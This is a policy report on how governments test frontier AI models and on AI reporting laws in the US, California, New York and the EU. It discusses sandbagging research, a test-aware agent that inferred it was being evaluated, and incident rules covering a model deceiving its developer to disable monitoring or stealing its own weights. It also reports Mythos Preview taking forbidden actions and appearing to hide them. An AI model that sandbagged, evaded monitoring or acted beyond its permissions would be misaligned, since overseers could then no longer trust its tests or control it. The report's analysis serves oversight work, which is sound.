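The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, shortly before OpenAI launched it, and concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second of these abilities.

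The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on different tasks, including finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard and none of those graded Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed Zero Energy, solved 17% of the Hard challenges. An official who saw only one of these assessments might have underestimated the older model or overestimated the newer one. Together, the assessments suggest that GPT-6 Astra can reliably take over a reasonably defended company network but still fails against the most difficult targets.

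### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

CAISI has halted its public reports, but those it published earlier in 2026 show how it tested models. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, so CAISI could run it on rented processors without asking the developer for anything. Even so, CAISI based its published results on the model's outputs and running costs rather than an inspection of the weights.

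The agency used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the list before seeing any results, so it could not pick tests that made a Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check it had set the model up properly. Two of the benchmarks used questions that had never been public. Developers train on much of the internet, so a model may already have seen the questions in a public test.

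| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model scores close to the American models on the public tests but well below them on the non-public ones. One explanation is familiarity with the public questions. Another is that the non-public tests require skills in which the model really is weaker, such as programming independently for long stretches.

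To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting each field equally. On CAISI's published scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. By this measure, DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models released two months earlier. A government that relied on DeepSeek's report would have thought the Chinese company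 was half a year closer to the frontier than CAISI's results indicated.

In July CAISI and UK AISI jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before Moonshot had released the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. One test they did run used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% because the test gives partial credit.

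On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded from that one success that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They were right not to wait for a higher score, because a single success proves that a model can do something.

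### What ten failures prove

A failure proves much less. Suppose a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that has failed all ten test runs could still succeed in about 26% of its attempts.

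| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Low success rates matter because attackers can try repeatedly. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a government test, but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 300 runs of Zero Energy would come to about $50,000, which a government can easily afford for its most important tests. A perfect score is more informative than it looks, since twelve successes in twelve runs rule out, with 95% confidence, any true success rate below about 78%.

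More runs only reduce the chance that a model failed through bad luck. If the testers' instructions are poor or their tools do not suit the model, the problem affects all 300 runs, and the formula's result applies only to that setup. This is called under-elicitation, and it affects experienced testers too. In the DeepSeek report, CAISI notes that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, tools and the amount of text it lets a model produce. A report of a negative result should therefore state how long the testers worked on elicitation and how much computing they allowed for each attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show that it could not do the job with the institute's tools and budget, but a well-funded intelligence service might still succeed with it.

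A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an open-source AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It had no particular reason to underperform, but a model that did would have had ample evidence that it was being tested.

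Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained models to do worse under certain conditions and looked for ways to catch them. They found that a model can sandbag without leaving any sign in its answers or written reasoning, because its deliberate mistakes can look like the ordinary mistakes of an honest model. The paper suggests that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Further training can bring back the hidden ability. It also fixes ordinary under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, so they don't need to know which problem they face. However, they need permission to train the model, which question-and-answer access doesn't give them.

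### The case for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers with black-box access, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot audit it rigorously. There are far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. If a dangerous request fails, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer, and the two cases call for different responses from a government. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

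With white-box access, testers can use the calculations inside the model to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, instead of guessing. They can also look for signs of knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues put source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This material helps auditors design better tests and trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

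Some newer research supports giving evaluators more than query access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. The paper also cites a result in which lie detectors that read a model's internal signals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

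Internal evidence can also mislead. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) reports that an AI auditor given information from inside a model cited it often, but tied its conclusions less closely to the documents in front of it and misused evidence more. The auditor could still write a plausible report in a control experiment where the internal evidence was invalid. Human experts might do better, but officials with little technical training could easily make the same mistake.

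*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box testing, because the results come from the actual system and reflect how it would behave in practice, whatever its internal design. Stronger access also brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. This argument works well if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but not if it sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms when tested.

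How much access officials need therefore depends on whether they want to show that a danger exists or that it doesn't. UK AISI could establish what the Astra models can do on Zero Energy without reading their weights, because a successful break-in can't be faked. To conclude that a model *can't* do something, officials have to rule out poor elicitation, where testers fail to bring out an ability, and sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning the model and examining its internal signals help a great deal with this.

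Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run whatever procedures they like on a model, but only indirectly, so that they cannot copy its weights. They say this permits every white-box technique they list, including fine-tuning and attacks based on the model's internal calculations. The model can stay on the developer's own machines while the auditors work remotely. NIST has announced that CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this kind of remote study. The main drawback is that the developer controls the equipment. It may see which tests the officials run, and the officials have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the company uses.

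### When the law can demand code

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a regulator investigating an incident usually starts with black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation for anything deeper. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, but European law gives officials a way to require deeper access.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are not enough to establish whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source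 code". The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the Commission may first hold talks with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable gave the Commission these powers from 2 August 2026.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not mention weights, although "technical means and tools" seems broad enough to include them. It also does not require the Commission to try other methods before asking for code. The Act limits access more strictly for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Under Article 74, a national authority may see their source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has found tests and documents insufficient. The Commission would be wise to try tests and documents first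 with frontier models too, since EU law generally requires officials to use no more power than they need for their purpose.

Trade agreements can limit governments' power to demand source code. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, forbids each country to demand source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by a person or company from one of the others. Canada could not, for example, require every American developer to deposit its code before selling a model there. A regulator or court may still demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided it guards against unauthorised disclosure. The agreement also has a general exception for essential security interests.

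The ban has limits. It protects foreign companies, so it does not stop the US government from demanding code from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It does not bind the EU, which is not a party. Whether weights count as source code is unsettled, because they come from a training run rather than being written by engineers. American support for such bans has also weakened. In October 2023 the United States stopped backing a similar rule in World Trade Organization talks, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

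Companies often call their code a trade secret, meaning valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Training code surely qualifies, but trade-secret law mainly forbids theft and misuse. It does not remove a government's legal power to demand information, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly exempts lawful government activity.

The law has more effect on what officials may do with the code once they have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution. If the government promises confidentiality and then reveals the secret, it may owe the company compensation. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code.

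### What code would add, and what it would risk

In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is at least plausible for performance alone, since a model's skills are in its weights. But officials also have questions about how a company built and runs its model. The code and training records could reveal whether the company trained the model on a government's test questions, what behaviour it rewarded, and whether it removed the safeguards from the version its own staff use. They could also show whether the system switches to a weaker model when it receives a suspicious request or recognises a tester's account.

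Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful precedent. Their software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up during them. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road instead of under the official test conditions, without any access to the code. Later analysis of the software showed how the trick worked and that engineers had put it there on purpose. An AI model's code might not help to establish responsibility in this way, because if a model learns during training to do badly on tests, the instruction was not written by an engineer and does not appear in the code.

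The harm from a leak depends on what officials hold. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 300 billion weights fills 600 gigabytes, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size. Training code fits on a memory stick. It won't run as a finished model, but it contains methods that a rival with enough computing power could use for every later model, and a company can't make those methods secret again. For a government that wants to stay ahead of its adversaries, losing the code could do more lasting damage than losing the weights.

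A government that collected code from every leading developer would also put all their secrets in one place, and foreign intelligence services would try hard to get them. Developers who now share early models voluntarily might share less if they expected the government to demand their code next.

Officials can avoid most of this by asking for code only when they have a question that tests cannot answer. If they suspect that a company trained its model on their test questions, they can ask to inspect the relevant training records and data-selection code on the company's own machines, with an engineer there to explain them. The officials would take away only their notes, and the company would keep the only copy of the records and code.

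## What have legal reporting duties required, and what have they yielded?

A developer that shares its test results voluntarily can stop at any time, so several governments have made some reporting a legal duty. The United States did so first, by presidential order in 2023, and ended the duty less than 15 months later. California and the European Union (EU) now have duties in force, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027.

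### The Defense Production Act reports

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. In the first, companies training or planning to train a very large model had to describe the training, how they protected it from intruders, who held the model weights and how they guarded them. They also had to report how the model had done in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to send any results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events and on whether the model could copy itself. In the second, anyone who built or bought a very large computing cluster had to tell the government where it was and how powerful it was.

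The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That would have taken 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of the time, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The two thresholds fit together. A cluster of this size running at 40% of its theoretical speed reaches 10^26 operations in about a month:

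10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Officials who knew where the clusters were would therefore have known who could train a reportable model, and roughly how fast, even if a company did not report the model itself.

Congress had passed no law specifically letting the president require AI developers to disclose information. Since 2017 it had enacted fewer than 30 bills that mentioned AI, nearly half of them as parts of spending or defence legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law best known for letting the government require factories to fill its orders first. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Officials must keep confidential answers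 secret unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

The duty began at the end of January 2024. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two companies could both report on cyber capability and send results that officials could not compare. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Reporting alone could not ensure this, because section 4.2 gave officials no power to delay a release.

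Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys defence suppliers and runs export controls, carried out a pilot survey and then proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model above 10^26 operations, building a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies, and possibly none. The six-month forecast was probably the most useful part, because government testers need advance notice.

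Trade groups and Republican politicians argued that the Defense Production Act exists to keep the military supplied, and that Biden was using it to regulate civilian software. Companies also worried about the work of filing every quarter and about how well the government would protect descriptions of their security measures. The Congressional Research Service records a broader complaint that new AI rules would stifle innovation, especially at small companies, and that the United States could lose its lead as a result. This rule was unlikely to affect small companies, because a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million with H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each.

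President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. The public record shows that the reporting duty took effect, but not which companies filed, what test results they sent or whether any official acted on them. By outside estimates, no model released while the order was in force had used 10^26 operations, so the filings may have dealt mainly with plans and computing clusters. There is no evidence on whether the reports made anyone safer. California and New York both later adopted the 10^26 threshold.

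### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a much lighter law that is mostly about disclosure, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026.

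The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A model at or below the compute threshold is not a frontier model under the law, even if a large developer trained it.

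A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, when it adds safeguards, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must then follow the framework, which makes once-voluntary promises binding, but it still chooses what to promise. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, although the Legislature's own findings call for "standardized" reporting. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer vague wording. If a company promises 40 hours of expert testing for every model, the state can show that it did only 20, but the state would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. The company may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification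 within 30 days.

When a developer releases a new model to outsiders, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

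SB 53 also requires large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Rules about release may miss such use, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, names SB 53 among the main laws that address it.

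The duty has two weaknesses, however. A developer can replace the three-month interval with any other "reasonable" schedule by informing Cal OES in writing. The duty is also only to summarise "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to send, unless its own framework committed it to make one.

#### Which incidents count

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is short and contains the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use.

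Few events qualify. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Only the remaining category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

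The rule on stolen weights is a serious weakness for national security. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it to Cal OES until the theft led to an injury, and by then the most useful time for a warning would have passed. The Legislature evidently saw that theft could matter without injury, because the same law's whistleblower provisions also count thefts of weights that cause property damage.

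The law is also poorly suited to how spies and criminals use AI. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the casualties or damage exceed set thresholds. In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, people chose the targets. A similar campaign today would probably not require a report.

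#### Who may see the reports and who enforces the law

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state will share incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with what companies call trade secrets redacted. Cal OES and the attorney general may also pass incident reports to the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but need not do so. The sharing provision does not mention internal-use summaries, which another provision restricts to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES could therefore learn that a developer considers its unreleased model dangerous and have no clear legal way to tell CAISI.

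Governments can also learn of risks from developers' employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from punishment by developers if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company and must give them monthly updates on its response. Other employees who notice a problem, such as a data-centre engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

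A large developer that fails to file a document, hides an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to them. The law gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company, test a model or stop a release. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough" and objected that there is no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

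SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a classified agreement with the Defense Department could prevent a developer from reporting some facts to the state. Cal OES may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amendment copied much of the text of California's law, including the definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. New York's law therefore has the same gap for stolen weights as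 California's.

The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) is stricter in several other ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they cannot postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas California requires them only to describe their approach. They can change the schedule for internal-use summaries only if the state agrees. A company that chooses to follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports must still send New York a copy of each report.

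The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department regulates banks and insurers, and since 2017 it has required them to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. The office may write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so it could ask about stolen weights without new legislation. It may also share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and the shared documents stay exempt from public-records requests.

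Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They have to name their contacts, offices and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years, which could help officials spot foreign influence. The office will publish the list of registered companies and charge them for its running costs. The state will know from the register whom to ask, but a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would not appear on it.

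Under New York's law, late registration costs $1,000 a day. A large developer that fails to report an incident or violates its own framework may have to pay up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. CSIS notes that the law, unlike California's, gives employees no whistleblower protection.

The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a team to enforce the Act, and the team was still hiring. Its other subjects include data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, according to James's *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026). It will also help to develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

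Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), which starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, it requires evaluations by outside experts. The drafters of both those laws included such a requirement at some stage and then removed it, according to CSIS.

All three laws may not last. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. Bills pending in Congress could override the three laws.

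### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's rules cover more models and give officials stronger powers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold. Developers can often work this out before training starts, so the notice may arrive months before there is a model to test.

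Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026. It can test a model, ask for its source code, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million.

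The Act's text is general, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance another way.

Signatories give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. The report, which is close to a safety case, describes the model's design and capabilities, the developer's tests and safeguards, any reports from external evaluators and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and the public gets at most a summary. A developer acting in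 good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The Code's incident deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code expressly counts the theft of model weights, including by the model itself, as a cybersecurity breach, which must be reported even if nobody is hurt.

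The EU's reporting rules are weaker for models that stay inside a company. The Model Report isn't due until a model reaches the market, so a developer could use a powerful model for its own research in California for months without submitting the report. The Commission might know from the early notification that the model exists, but it would have no test results.

### The duties side by side

| | US order 14110 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
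|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | October 2023 to January 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
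| Content | Training plans, weight security, red-team results, clusters | Framework, release reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Same as California, plus registration and owners | Notification, framework, Model Reports, incidents |
| Incident deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
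| Publicity | Confidential | Frameworks and release reports public, the rest confidential | Same as California, plus a public list of companies | Summaries public where needed, the rest confidential |

A short incident deadline is of little use if the incident never qualifies. Four invented events show how far the definitions differ.

| Event | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign agency copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No incident report | Report within five days |
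| A model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring during ordinary work, and does no damage | Report, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably no incident report |
| Hackers direct a model in an attack that closes a regional power grid for good, at a cost of $200 million | Probably no report, unless someone dies or is injured after a loss of control or a theft of weights | Report within two days |
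| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Report within ten days |

The American laws are better at covering early signs that a model is turning against its developer, but they leave the developer to decide whether its own model has shown a "materially increased" risk. When Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos Preview taking forbidden actions and appearing to hide them, it published the finding. Another company could decide that similar cases were too minor to report, and Cal OES would have no test results to check that decision against. The EU's definitions are much better at covering theft and sabotage, the events a security service would most want to hear about.

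A company that signed the Code and also operates in California and New York might have to report the death in the last row to three governments by three different deadlines. The New York report would be due first, within 72 hours, and would be the least reliable, since that is rarely enough time to find out why a complex system failed. Both states let the developer amend its report later.

### What governments have learned so far

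Nobody outside the AI Office can tell how good the EU's Model Reports are, because the full versions are confidential. The Commission has also had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether the threat of a fine has improved what developers send. New York's law has not taken effect, so it has no results yet, and its first annual report is due in 2028.

California has the longest experience with legal reporting duties of any American state. The most visible disclosures under its law, SB 53, are the frameworks and system cards on companies' websites, but the law is not responsible for most of them. The Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview while SB 53 was in force, but it had published such documents for years before. The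 law does add a minimum, since a company that stops publishing, perhaps because a rival is ahead, now risks a penalty.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 a year after its passage in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. They write that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since become documented concerns, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. Yet under SB 53's definition, a model could break into a database without causing a reportable incident, provided it did not deceive its developer and the damage stayed small.

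The Carnegie report identifies several basic choices that are still important to get right, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports by urgency. It concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must become better able to evaluate models. Both points support ARI's earlier criticism. California now relies on developers' disclosures but has yet to build most of the means to check them. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Their expertise makes the report useful for officials, but it is not a view from outside the field.

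The main missing evidence is what the state has received in confidence. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which invites developers and the public to submit reports, gives no figures for incidents or internal-use summaries. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a low number of reports would mean that little went wrong, that the definition of an incident excluded most of what went wrong, or that companies failed to report it. They also cannot tell whether a summary has ever led an official to act, for example by warning an electricity company.

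From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on warnings from employees. The Department of Technology must also advise each year on whether the definitions still cover frontier models, and could then reconsider the 10^26 threshold. But Cal OES must anonymize and aggregate its figures and omit anything that would reveal trade secrets or harm security. There are so few frontier developers that even a plain description of one incident could identify the company, so Cal OES may publish little more than a count. Legislators could use a count to see whether the reporting duty is working at all, but they would need details of each case to decide whether the law should cover stolen weights.

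## How does the voluntary US system work?

The federal reporting duty ended in January 2025, and no other has replaced it. In 2026 the US government asked developers to show it their models before release. It signed testing agreements in May, issued an executive order and a national security memorandum in June, finished a framework for early access in August and obtained a joint promise from six companies in September. A company that refused every request would break no federal law, although it might lose government contracts.

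### The testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate the companies' models before and after public release, and research frontier capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

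OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI from August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that both companies had since renegotiated their agreements and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, several of them on models not yet released.

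That total is hard to interpret because an evaluation might be a few days of automated tests or several weeks of work with outside experts, and the count may include Chinese models that CAISI could test without anyone's permission. It does show that CAISI had staff and methods in place before the White House wrote its order. Companies can also benefit from the evaluations. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that Microsoft already tests its models extensively, but that government evaluators add expertise in national security.

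### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to strengthen the defences of government networks. Section 3, which covers developers, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up a testing process and a framework for early access. The order requires them only to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and does not name CAISI itself. A developer might therefore have to deal with two sets of federal testers. The Congressional Research Service finds that the order leaves the agencies' technical roles unclear.

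Clause (a) requires the agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

Classification lets the tests draw on secret intelligence and keeps the questions out of developers' training data. But it also prevents developers from looking up the threshold and outsiders from judging whether it is sensible. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials.

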